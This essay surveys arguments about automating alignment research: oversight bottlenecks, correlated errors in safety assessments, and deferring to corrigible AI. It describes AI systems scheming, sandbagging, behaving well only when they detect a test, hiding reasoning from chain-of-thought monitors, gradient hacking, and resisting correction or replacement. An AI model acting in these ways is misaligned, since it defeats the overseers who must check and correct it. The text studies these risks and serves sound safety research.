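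Circularity would matter less if people could try an AI's solution, watch it fail and correct it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one attempt. They compare the problem to that of space probes, as Adler explains in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a craft enters its atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they didn't anticipate those conditions perfectly. Rocket engineers also have more precise methods than alignment researchers do. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argued that some difficulties may appear only at higher levels of capability, and that a fast gain in capability may simultaneously break many of the conditions that earlier alignment methods relied on. Success with weaker systems would then be poor evidence that the same methods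 will work on a more capable one.

### More output than anyone can read

Even if the first automated researchers deserve some trust, people would have to keep checking their work. Lermen argues that there would be far too much to check. His estimate compares 10,000 AI agents with 1,000 full-time human readers.

- **Agents:** 10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 10^12 tokens a day.
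- **Readers:** 1,000 people × 250 words a minute × 2,400 minutes a week ≈ 6 × 10^8 words a week, or about 10^8 words a day.

Lermen treats a word as roughly one token, so the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the readers can read. He expects the ratio to grow, because the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents grows at the same rate from September 2026, the ratio reaches about a million by September 2030. That projection leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would increase the ratio further.

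The estimate assumes that the company has enough computing power to run the agents' experiments, and that while some agents wait for results, others use the spare capacity. The speed of 1,000 tokens a second comes from a chipmaker's test of one model, and other models may be slower. But even if the true output were a hundredth of the estimate, it would still be a hundred times more than 1,000 people could read.

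But nobody reads everything in human research either. The head of a laboratory doesn't read every notebook, and much of what the agents write would be code, logs and abandoned ideas. People only need to see the parts that safety depends on.

### Sampling and summarising

One option is to read a random sample. Suppose the readers see one passage in 10,000 and recognise any flaw in what they read. If a flaw is visible in only one passage, they have a 0.01% chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance, they need it to be visible in about 30,000 passages, or about three million at Lermen's ratio for 2030. Random sampling can therefore find flaws that recur often, but it is likely to miss a single bad decision, such as choosing a test that doesn't measure what everyone thinks it does.

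The other option is to have AI systems summarise the work or choose what people should read. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for instance, proposes automated monitors that take little compute and pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. Lermen agrees that people will need something like this, but he argues that the overseer must itself be reliable and aligned, and that producing such a system is one of the aims of alignment research. The overseer would choose which one ten-thousandth of the work people see. The circularity objection therefore applies to the overseer as well as to the AI systems doing the research.

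The overseer does have an easier job than the researchers. People can compare its summaries with the originals, or plant known errors in the research and count how many it reports. They can also use an older, weaker model as the overseer, one they have studied for a long time. So they can have some justified trust in the overseer without fully solving alignment. These tests are much less useful, though, if the overseer behaves well only when it recognises a test.

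Lermen cites evidence that this is a real possibility. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 29%. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly when the researchers suppressed the internal representation of this awareness, so at least some of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on its sense that it was in a test. Another study he cites found that, among openly available models, such awareness increases predictably with size. A weaker overseer may therefore be easier to test, but it will also understand less of what it is supposed to oversee.

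Overseers can also read the automated researchers' chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A joint paper by people from most of the major labs called this a real but fragile opportunity. But models don't always reason in their chain of thought. Some experiments have trained models to reason in internal numerical states instead of words, and others have shown that models can carry out hidden computation while producing meaningless filler. Lermen points out that an automated researcher told to make AI more efficient might adopt such methods for its successors. It could make its successors harder to oversee even if it had no wish to escape oversight.

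He also expects people to pay less attention over time. Research on other kinds of automation shows that operators check less once a system has performed well for a while, and alignment research is already hard to spot-check. False alarms make this worse. Even from a correct alarm, people learn only that something is wrong, not how to fix it.

### What scheming would change

Lermen's estimate also applies to honest systems, which can make errors that nobody notices. Scheming makes the problem harder in several other ways, which Carlsmith describes even though he favours automating alignment research.

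Comparisons with other sciences lose most of their value, since a scheming AI could do honest work in biology but dishonest work in alignment research. Human scientists' good record of evaluating each other's work is also less reassuring than it looks, because they have rarely had to evaluate work from colleagues who wanted the whole project to fail.

Scheming also raises the standard of evidence. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. You would check it differently if you thought the employee wanted to ruin the company than if you were worried about carelessness or eagerness for good performance reviews. A test that rewards cheating may expose a system that seeks high scores, but it reveals less about a schemer, which may pass up the reward to pursue longer-term aims. A schemer might also sabotage the research, so evaluators would have to guard against more than ordinary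 mistakes.

If the system withheld good work, which researchers call sandbagging, even perfect evaluation wouldn't be enough, because people can't evaluate a proposal they never receive. Carlsmith notes that an AI system that had escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, presumably so that its successors share its aims. A schemer might therefore be able to solve the problem and have a reason to keep the answer to itself. How serious this is depends partly on whether training can force systems to do their best on tasks whose results people can check. Carlsmith thinks there are promising methods for this, but they only help with alignment research if people first make it checkable.

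In 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If systems able to do top-level alignment research arrived soon, he thought they might resemble those models and not scheme either. Scheming requires a system to understand its situation, make plans and have long-term aims, and alignment research might not require all of that.

Carlsmith has also met people who think that any AI doing science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. On one version of this view, such a system would start to reflect on what it really wants, notice that this differs from what humans want, and decide to disempower them. He points out that the view makes strong predictions about which kinds of science non-scheming systems can do. In principle, AI systems could refute it by doing top-level science without scheming, but people would need a reliable way to tell that they weren't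 scheming.

If the available systems turn out to scheme, Carlsmith thinks the first response should be to look for another plan, such as holding back AI development. He regards getting alignment research from known schemers as a frightening last resort. It would require very robust checks on the work, ways to prevent the systems from withholding their best efforts, and restrictions that leave them no other dangerous options. He is more hopeful about this for empirical than for conceptual research, and thinks the main aim should be to stop depending on schemers as soon as possible.

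### What makes a failure unrecoverable

Developers who discover a serious problem with a model today can go back to an earlier model, retrain the faulty one, or pause. Lermen calls an alignment failure unrecoverable when a misaligned system is capable enough to resist correction and prevent its own replacement, leaving none of these options. A flaw doesn't meet this definition merely because people have overlooked it or because repairing it would be expensive.

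Going back to an earlier model helps only if that model doesn't have the same flaw. Retraining requires people to know what went wrong, or to have help from systems without the flaw. A pause works only if the people in charge can stop the system and realise they should. Automation can make all of these conditions harder to meet before any system is able to resist. If several generations of AI researchers have worked on each other's training, for example, it may be hard to know which earlier model is safe to return to.

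Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence made with present methods to be just as deadly if humans had done every experiment themselves, so automation isn't the main cause of the danger in their argument. They object to automated alignment research because they think it can't prevent the disaster. Lermen thinks automation adds to the danger. Research output comes to depend on how many agents a company can run rather than on the number of human researchers, and the agents may choose designs that people find harder to monitor. He also expects automation to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

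His remaining premise is that AI research would begin to accelerate itself. If C is the research ability of an automated researcher and it improves in proportion to its present level, then

dC/dt = kC, and so C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

Computing power for AI has already been doubling about every seven months, and the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight. Together, these trends double "effective compute", the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7). But so far the human researchers haven't themselves become faster or smarter as AI improved. If automated researchers do, the period between human-level and strongly superhuman systems could be very short, leaving little time to study one generation and apply the lessons to the next. Lermen acknowledges that the model ignores possible bottlenecks,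 such as slow experiments, limited data and hardware, and ideas that become harder to find.

Neither automated research nor superhuman capability is enough on its own to cause the failure Lermen describes. If humans took thirty years to build a strongly superhuman system without automated research, it could still mislead its developers and resist correction, but they would have had years to study each of its predecessors. If automated researchers produced far more than anyone could read, the company's staff might have no idea whether the research was any good, but they could still stop it as long as none of the systems was capable enough to resist being shut down. Automation makes it more likely that a company reaches dangerous capability before it has understood the systems that led to it.

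How much automation matters therefore depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable. The critical reviewer thinks an AI that gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level could almost certainly conquer humanity. If it took a decade to become clearly but not dramatically smarter than any human at every task, he thinks it probably couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their argument depends on a fast takeoff. If they are right, slowing or restricting automated research would only postpone the disaster, but if Lermen's premises are the important ones, doing so could restore much of people's ability to notice and correct mistakes.

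### What they propose instead

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the research. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, they want governments to criminalise it, monitor powerful computers and forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. An international coalition would destroy data centres that broke the rules, by cyberattack or airstrike if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war.

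A halt wouldn't solve alignment by itself. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if the most powerful actors all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, because chips are widespread and published algorithms keep improving, which lets weaker and weaker actors build dangerous AI. Ordinary human researchers could use the extra time to continue the work, but Yudkowsky and Soares put some of their hope in engineering people who would be better at producing new insights than scientists such as Judea Pearl or John von Neumann.

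Carlsmith also supports careful efforts to enhance human researchers, though he wouldn't rely on them. The main advantage is that enhanced humans might have human-like values by default, whereas developers have to find out how to give such values to an AI. Biological enhancement would probably take a long time, and the enhanced researchers would still be few and slow compared with AI systems. Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, could produce researchers who work fast and can be copied. AI systems might help develop this technology, but Carlsmith expects that even with their help it would require a significant slowdown in AI development. Using their help would also mean depending on AI research in another difficult field, although that research might be easier for people to check than alignment research.

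Human-like values may not be enough either. Clymer thinks most people, even ethical ones, would fail to keep democratic institutions in power if given unlimited power. He recalls a seemingly kind college friend who said he would kill everyone and replace them with matter that experiences as much pleasure as possible. Enhanced or emulated researchers would need some supervision too, though people have much more experience with human motives than with AI motives.

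The critical reviewer doubts both that governments could enforce a halt for decades and that a shortage of brilliant insights is the main obstacle. He compares AI safety to creating an army that won't stage a coup. Many tests give moderately good evidence that soldiers will obey civilian authorities, and the reasons they might not are fairly well understood. The hard part is predicting how they will behave in situations unlike the tests. A commenter replied that making an AI as reliable as such an army would require solving alignment in general, including getting the AI to know when to disobey an illegal order. The comparison suggests better testing as an alternative to smarter researchers, but it doesn't remove the problem of a system becoming too capable for its tests.

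People can reject an unsupervised handoff without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about the alignment problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the total effort required with that of past engineering projects and concludes that AI safety is probably easier than the Apollo programme, though harder than the steam engine. Its author guesses that the work is 10 to 20% done, but still doubts that people will finish in time and isn't comfortable with letting a generally capable AI align itself unsupervised.

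Lermen himself proposes much less than a halt. He wants researchers to treat automating AI research as a separate safety problem and to study automated alignment research further. If developers rely on reading a model's chain of thought for oversight, he wants them to track whether training is making it less readable.

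## The case that it fails through errors nobody notices

Most arguments for a point of no return involve AI systems that deceive people or resist correction. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues, four researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system is scheming. They are concerned that the research could look convincing but contain serious errors, so that a company deploys a misaligned system in the belief that it is safe. They set aside two more familiar failures, in which AI systems sabotage the research, or people and AI systems together find no way to align the next system and know that they have failed. They think automated research is likely to contain errors that nobody has noticed, but they say only that these errors *could* lead to catastrophe, and they don't estimate how probable that is.

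They assume that no AI researcher is scheming, but the AI researchers in their account may still be careless, overconfident or prone to cheating. A system that sometimes cheats on a task to get a better score doesn't count as scheming.

### Agent N and Agent N+1

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. Someone then has to estimate, from all the evidence, the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. This "overall safety assessment" can be a detailed argument for safety, a risk report or one person's judgement. If it is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to align and assess Agent N+2.

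The assessment has to show that the risk is low and be calibrated, meaning that among many systems given a 1% risk of scheming, about 1% are scheming. An estimate of 40% may be calibrated, but it gives the company no reason to deploy. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

The plan needs an Agent 0 that isn't scheming, and steps in capability small enough that each agent can do the research its successor requires. A single wrong assessment can make the plan fail. If Agent 5 honestly but wrongly concludes that Agent 6 is safe, a scheming Agent 6 may join the staff that assesses Agent 7, where it could sabotage the work even though no earlier agent sabotaged anything.

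Even at the assistant stage, agents make many small judgement calls. For example, an agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret the model's response and how to present the results. Later, agents also invent metrics and research programmes and write more of the safety assessment, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. Human researchers then act roughly like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

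### Two judgements that are hard to check

Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Some other tasks lack such clear criteria, but people still judge them well. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture, even though hardly anyone could define exactly what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

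Two such tasks are central to a safety assessment. The first is choosing what to measure. People can't safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use proxies, such as an honesty test, signals inside the model, or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well the results predict how the system they want to deploy will behave. For example, if a model answers honestly on 98% of the questions in an honesty test, people still have to judge whether it would be honest about a flaw in its successor.

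The second task is combining the evidence. This is not simple, because studies often share methods and assumptions and so are not independent. The overall assessment can then be badly wrong even if no individual study is.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If people treat the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if the theory is wrong, they can all mislead at once.

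They don't put numbers on this, but an illustration with invented ones shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people initially think Agent N+1 is as likely to be scheming as not. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.9 and a scheming model with probability 0.45. Agent N+1 passes all ten. If the studies are independent, the probability that it is scheming is

0.45^10 / (0.9^10 + 0.45^10) = 1/1025, or about 0.1%.

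Each pass halves the odds of scheming, so ten passes divide them by 1,024.

Now suppose all ten studies share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, for instance that a scheming model can't recognise this kind of test. If the assumption is false, a scheming model passes each study with probability 0.9, just as a safe one does. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is therefore

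0.8 × 0.45^10 + 0.2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.07,

compared with 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 for a safe model. The probability that Agent N+1 is scheming is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.35), or about 17%. An assessor who overlooked the shared assumption would report 0.1%, even if nobody had made a mistake in any of the ten studies.

| Studies passed | Risk of scheming if the studies are independent | Risk of scheming if they share the assumption |
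|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

More studies of the same kind barely help, because the risk can't fall below one in six. Studies that rely on a different assumption help much more. If five of the ten relied on one assumption and five on another, each with its own 20% chance of being false, the risk would be about 5%. The ten passes should also raise the probability that the shared assumption is false from 20% to 33%, since all ten studies are more likely to pass a model if they can't tell a scheming model from a safe one.

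People can only make these corrections if they know what the studies have in common. Sometimes this is obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to read a model's internal workings. It is harder to see when the agents have learned the same bias from their training, the human reviewers share a blind spot, or the whole field takes a concept for granted. A group of papers can also depend on each other in ways that comparing them two at a time doesn't reveal.

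New dependencies between studies can appear suddenly. Many studies might assume that a model can't do gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training. If Agent N+1 learns to do it, all of those studies fail together. Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they underestimated how many mortgages could default at the same time.

Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make it easier to see how those papers depend on each other. But if an agent picks them, people have to trust its judgement about which are important.

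### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also choose bad proxies and combine evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find it harder to spot such errors in AI research:

1. Agents learn from human approval to a greater extent than human researchers do. Training discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers are worst at finding. Further training could make this worse.
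2. Agents make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. An agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could give itself away in places no reviewer would think to check.
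3. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents can produce so many studies that people can't trace how they depend on each other, and reviewers under time pressure will miss more.
5. Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use alien concepts or rules of thumb that an AI system has picked up from vast amounts of data.

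Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Unfamiliar mistakes may be easy to find once people know what to look for, as the file name would be. A company could reduce shared errors by using models from several developers, though those models probably share much of their training data. The worry about arguments people can't follow applies mainly to later stages. The effect of training on human approval is harder to avoid, because it can begin as soon as agents do work that people can't judge reliably. Human scientists also learn what referees like, but they go through far fewer rounds of feedback.

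Errors could also build on each other once agents design the metrics. At present, people mostly define the metrics and agents try to improve the scores. If an agent invents a metric with a flaw that nobody notices, all later research that optimises for it will have the same flaw.

### Why trial and error may not correct them

In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that a whole field can judge badly and still make progress if it can test its hypotheses. Fields where testing is harder, such as psychology, correct their mistakes less well and can become less reliable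 over time.

In alignment research, the most informative test may also be the most dangerous. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while the results of a safe test in a petri dish may not carry over to patients. As a reader of Carlsmith's essay also pointed out, capabilities researchers get fairly direct and safe feedback from measures such as profit, and they can try again after a failure. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then fix the model.

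Griffin adds that he isn't claiming capabilities research is safe, since it could produce a misaligned system even though collecting the feedback does no harm. He leaves open whether any alignment research tasks have reasonably direct and safe feedback, and considers that question central to whether automated alignment research can work.

His argument is strongest for systems that could do irreparable damage. With weaker systems, people can discover that an assessment was wrong and learn from it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because they often state their intentions in their chain of thought or take obviously deceptive actions. But a good record with such models could make the assessors seem better calibrated than they were, because an assessment that missed a model's scheming would look correct if the model behaved well while it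 was weak.

### Replies

One reply is that human alignment research has the same faults. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. But if such checks are rare, human research sets a low standard for AI systems to match, and the field lacks habits that would help it catch AI errors. AI agents could make replication much easier, although copies of the same model might repeat each other's mistakes.

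How much this reply helps depends on the decision. Only the difference in errors matters when people are choosing between human and AI researchers, but all the errors matter when they are deciding whether to deploy a superintelligence. Human experts working alone would also have to choose proxies and combine correlated evidence.

Another reply is to give automated researchers only tasks with measurable results. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic argues in its post on automated researchers that having agents reduce well-known alignment failures is comparatively safe, because a fix is tested against a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests that people could extend this approach to areas without an existing score by writing a rubric, letting agents optimise for it, and refining it until it is hard to cheat.

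Clear scores make it harder for an agent to succeed just by persuading someone, but people still have to decide what the scores mean. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for how models behave in deployment and that they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Restricting agents to measurable tasks therefore leaves the overall safety assessment to people. That may be a sensible way to use AI agents in research, but it doesn't show how people could justify handing over the assessment too.

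A reader of Leike's post objected that even ordinary tasks, such as writing code or choosing what to plot, involve many judgement calls, and that closely related models would make the same mistakes throughout. Leike replied that most of these calls don't matter much. As long as people evaluate the important results, he expects them to notice shared errors and adjust the agents' instructions. He agreed that improving models' performance on tasks that are hard to judge is one of the plan's weakest points. His answer is convincing for errors that people recognise when they see the results, but less so for a shared assumption that doesn't look like an error in any one study.

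People who know that some AI research is bad, but not which parts, might also respond by giving all of it less weight. They would then learn less from each study, and the main harm would be slower progress rather than false confidence. But a moderate discount may not be enough. In the illustration, counting the ten studies as five independent ones would still give a risk of 3%, when the correct figure is 17%. A company that wants to deploy its next model also has an incentive to keep the discount small.

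Others hope that AI researchers will produce a theory of alignment instead of a collection of test results. A well-supported theory could replace many weak pieces of evidence with a few strong ones, which would be much easier to combine. But people would then have to judge whether the theory is correct, and they may be unable to follow the argument for it.

### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, because trial and error is too risky and human approval is unreliable. They examine generalisation and scalable oversight as ways to achieve this.

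Generalisation means training agents on tasks that people can judge and relying on what the agents learn to carry over to tasks that people can't judge. For example, people who want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to check. To predict well, the agent might have to learn a lot about why models behave as they do.

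However, this training only teaches the agent how models behave in those tests. If the tests are a poor measure of honesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly may still design bad experiments. To find out whether the training worked, people would have to judge the agent's experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place. Carlsmith's proposal to train a model on level 1 problems and check it on level 2 has the same difficulty at level 3.

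Some people expect that training models on a wider range of checkable tasks will also improve their judgement on other tasks. Models already write well, for example, although good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can reliably recognise good writing, so developers had useful feedback to train on. They worry less that an agent will lose its skill when it moves from training to real use, because developers can keep training it on data from that use.

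They see two ways to check whether an easier task is a good substitute for a hard one. Researchers could learn enough about how generalisation works to predict when a skill will carry over, as Carlsmith hopes. Or people could get better at judging the hard task itself, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

Training judges, designing better interfaces and organising structured expert discussions could all improve human judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. Many scalable oversight methods split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim, and a person may only need to judge the one step that their disagreement depends on.

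Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For example, a person might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

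Combining the answers is also a problem. Debate typically breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so if every step is correct, the conclusion is too. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other. In the illustration, a judge could evaluate each of the ten studies correctly and still arrive at a risk of 0.1%, because none of the ten questions is about what the studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle this adequately.

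Safety engineers have proposed mapping such dependencies with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others. The networks could help with the dependencies people know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, to test how much information they had kept. People would have less to check and fewer results to combine, but the new studies could reproduce the original conclusions perfectly and still contain the false assumption behind them.

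Experiments have not yet shown that scalable oversight works on such tasks. Leike's best guess for why Anthropic lacked progress in 2025 is that the tasks with known answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason couldn't help much. If he is right, the results are weak evidence about whether scalable oversight would work for alignment research, where reasoning probably does help. Researchers would need better test cases to find out.

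## Handing over only to systems that would improve their successors

Some researchers would hand over alignment research only to AI systems that are just capable enough to do it, and only once those systems would make their successors more aligned than they are themselves. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny take this position in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in February 2026. Clymer took a similar position in 2025.

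Greenblatt uses "deferring" to mean more than handing over alignment research. The AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, make strategic decisions, and deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects. Humans would keep control of long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth. He thinks deferring is probably the best strategy available to a developer who has run out of time, but that it carries huge risks and that more time would be much better.

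### What the first systems must be like

The first systems must not be scheming. Greenblatt mostly assumes that people have solved this problem separately, because his plan relies on testing how systems behave, and a schemer could fake good behavior. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data, that no outsider can hijack the systems after the tests, and that the systems don't behave differently just because they can tell they are being tested. These are big assumptions, and much of the case for a point of no return rests on reasons to doubt them.

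The systems also need good judgement on questions where nobody can check their answers, such as which research direction to pursue or when to build a more capable successor. Greenblatt suggests they should match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and try about as hard as those experts would. The result should be as acceptable as the work of a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. He admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough.

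The systems would have to keep this up for a long time. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working at fifty times human speed for months, which is a decade or two of human work for each copy. Over that time, the copies could talk each other into a delusion, or a bad idea could spread among them. They would also have to still want to keep their aims after thinking at length about themselves and their situation.

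A common objection is that safety researchers disagree so much that matching their judgement can't be enough. Greenblatt thinks that people with views as different as those of Nate Soares and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, would all do well enough. Poor judgement might make the work five times slower, but he doesn't think it would greatly increase the risk if the systems had a moderate amount of time. He also expects experiments to settle many of the disagreements. His claim about risk is hard to accept if Soares is right that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, since a researcher who wrongly rejected that view could build one. Greenblatt is more convincing when he argues that human researchers would face the same disagreements if they did the work themselves.

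Finally, the systems have to be *corrigible*, by which Greenblatt means that a system follows the orders of a designated group of people, is honest with them, and lets them change the rules it follows. It doesn't manipulate them, and it tries to stop others, including AI systems it builds, from interfering with their control. Developers could instead try to build a system that pursues good outcomes directly, but he thinks this would be harder and riskier. With a corrigible system, people can still change their minds about what they want.

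People wouldn't have to hand over everything at once. If the systems were trustworthy in everything but strategy, humans could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of systems could take over. Greenblatt thinks this period should end once the systems are reliably improving their successors, because human work would quickly become too slow to compete.

To find out whether a system qualifies, developers could give it problems that researchers have done good but unpublished work on, and see whether it reaches the same results. They could set traps that make misbehaviour look easy and rewarding. They could also run a long trial. If the systems would have five months to work after handoff, a one-month trial at fifty times human speed would cover about four years of human work, and people would only have to assume that good behaviour lasts five times longer than they had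 observed. But people might need months or years to check four years of conceptual research.

### Why the least capable system that can do the job

Greenblatt wants to defer to systems no smarter than top human experts because he thinks, as Carlsmith does, that smarter ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee and restrain. If the weaker systems turned out to be scheming, people would have a slightly better chance of regaining control, though he doesn't count on this.

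A more capable system would finish the work sooner, but he thinks this matters little. Systems at the level of top human experts might already run more than thirty times faster than people, and humans would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handoff anyway. Whether he is right depends on how much work remains. At twenty times human speed, a year of human work would take only 18 days, but twenty years of it would take a year. Even then, the first systems could decide whether to defer to more capable ones, and they could study the question for much longer than people could.

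He also worries that a company might keep postponing the handoff while it makes its models more capable, because handing over control sounds more frightening than training a somewhat better model. The company would then defer to systems that are more dangerous than necessary.

The plan fails if no system can be just capable enough. To have good judgement in fields with little data, an AI may need to learn from few examples as well as the best human experts do. But such an AI could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Greenblatt guesses that this kind of learning isn't necessary, but he isn't confident, and he says the doubt makes deferring look substantially less attractive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, so they would expect the first system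 that qualifies to be far too dangerous already.

Developers could make it more likely that safe candidates exist by improving the skills that safety work needs, such as conceptual research, forecasting and strategic judgement, before dangerous ones. Companies have less commercial reason to work on some of the skills needed for safety than on coding, so Greenblatt thinks extra effort could make AI systems able to take over safety work sooner.

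### The self-correcting region

Defenders of handing alignment research over to AI systems believe that the first systems only have to start out close enough to perfect alignment, because they will then correct their own faults and those of their successors. Few people would expect the plan to work if the first systems had to be perfectly aligned. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the defenders' argument in *Corrigibility*, a post from June 2017.

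Christiano argued that a corrigible AI would want its successors to share its *overseer's* preferences rather than its own. It may know the overseer's preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the next system to understand them better. Researchers often expect an AI to pass on its own preferences, in which case its successors would inherit any slight errors and might add to them. For example, if an AI wrongly believed that its developers cared more about speed than thoroughness and wanted to preserve its own preferences, it would train a hasty successor, whereas a corrigible AI would help the developers discover the mistake and build a successor without it.

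Many slightly different starting points would therefore lead to the same good outcome. Christiano called this range of starting points a "broad basin of attraction". AI systems that started within it would recover from small mistakes.

Christiano called his argument a simplification and didn't expect it to convince everyone. He thought some small changes to an AI would certainly push it off course, so developers would have to design it to make those changes unlikely. He also distinguished this kind of corrigibility from the kind where an AI accepts correction only because it serves the AI's own long-term values. If such an AI's values differed even slightly from its overseer's, the two would become adversaries. Corrigibility that an AI learns in training may also fail in unfamiliar situations.

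Yudkowsky raised a related objection, which Christiano discusses in the same post. A weak AI might seem corrigible, but once it became more intelligent it might reconsider the principle behind its behaviour and reach an extreme conclusion. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it could examine and reject. Other critics doubt that the basin exists until somebody knows how to keep an AI's aims stable while it learns and reflects. They also point out that nobody can measure corrigibility directly, so developers can't simply train a system until it has enough.

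Greenblatt extends the idea to a "Basin of Good Deference". A system is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems it builds are better in all three respects, without causing a catastrophe along the way. Corrigibility alone isn't enough, because a corrigible system with poor judgement might try to build a better successor and fail. These improvements also have to keep up with the growth in capability, because other AI projects will keep advancing.

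He feels "pretty confident" that something like this basin is real, but says it is unclear how it works and how hard it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, people could still defer to AI systems on other tasks, but not on making further deference go well. They would need a different plan, such as pausing for several decades or building emulated human minds. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

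Greenblatt estimates that if the first handoff goes well, the systems have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over other dangers, though he puts a question mark after the figure. The estimate excludes the risk that the first handoff goes badly. If people had a 50% chance of starting with suitable systems, and a bad start always ended in disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

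In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Clymer describes how the correction might work. A group of AI agents could diversify so that its members start to go wrong at different times. The others would notice from their behaviour or with tools such as lie detectors, and would fix the problem or tell the humans. Humans would only have to make sure that this process works at the beginning. Clymer offers this as an example and expects the agents to find better methods. This method relies on the agents having different faults, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same weights and training data to make the same mistakes.

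### Two toy models of drift

Two simple models show how much depends on self-correction. All the numbers are invented.

If each generation has a 3% risk of failure and failures are never repaired, the earlier toy calculation gives a chance of 0.97^n that the first n generations are all aligned. This is about 86% after five generations, 54% after twenty and 22% after fifty. To have a 90% chance of getting through twenty generations, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

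The result is very different if each generation is better than the last at aligning its successor. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 3% and halves with every generation. The chance that the chain never fails is about 94%, however long it continues, because nearly all the risk comes from the first few steps. This is why people who believe in a basin care far more about the first handoff than the twentieth.

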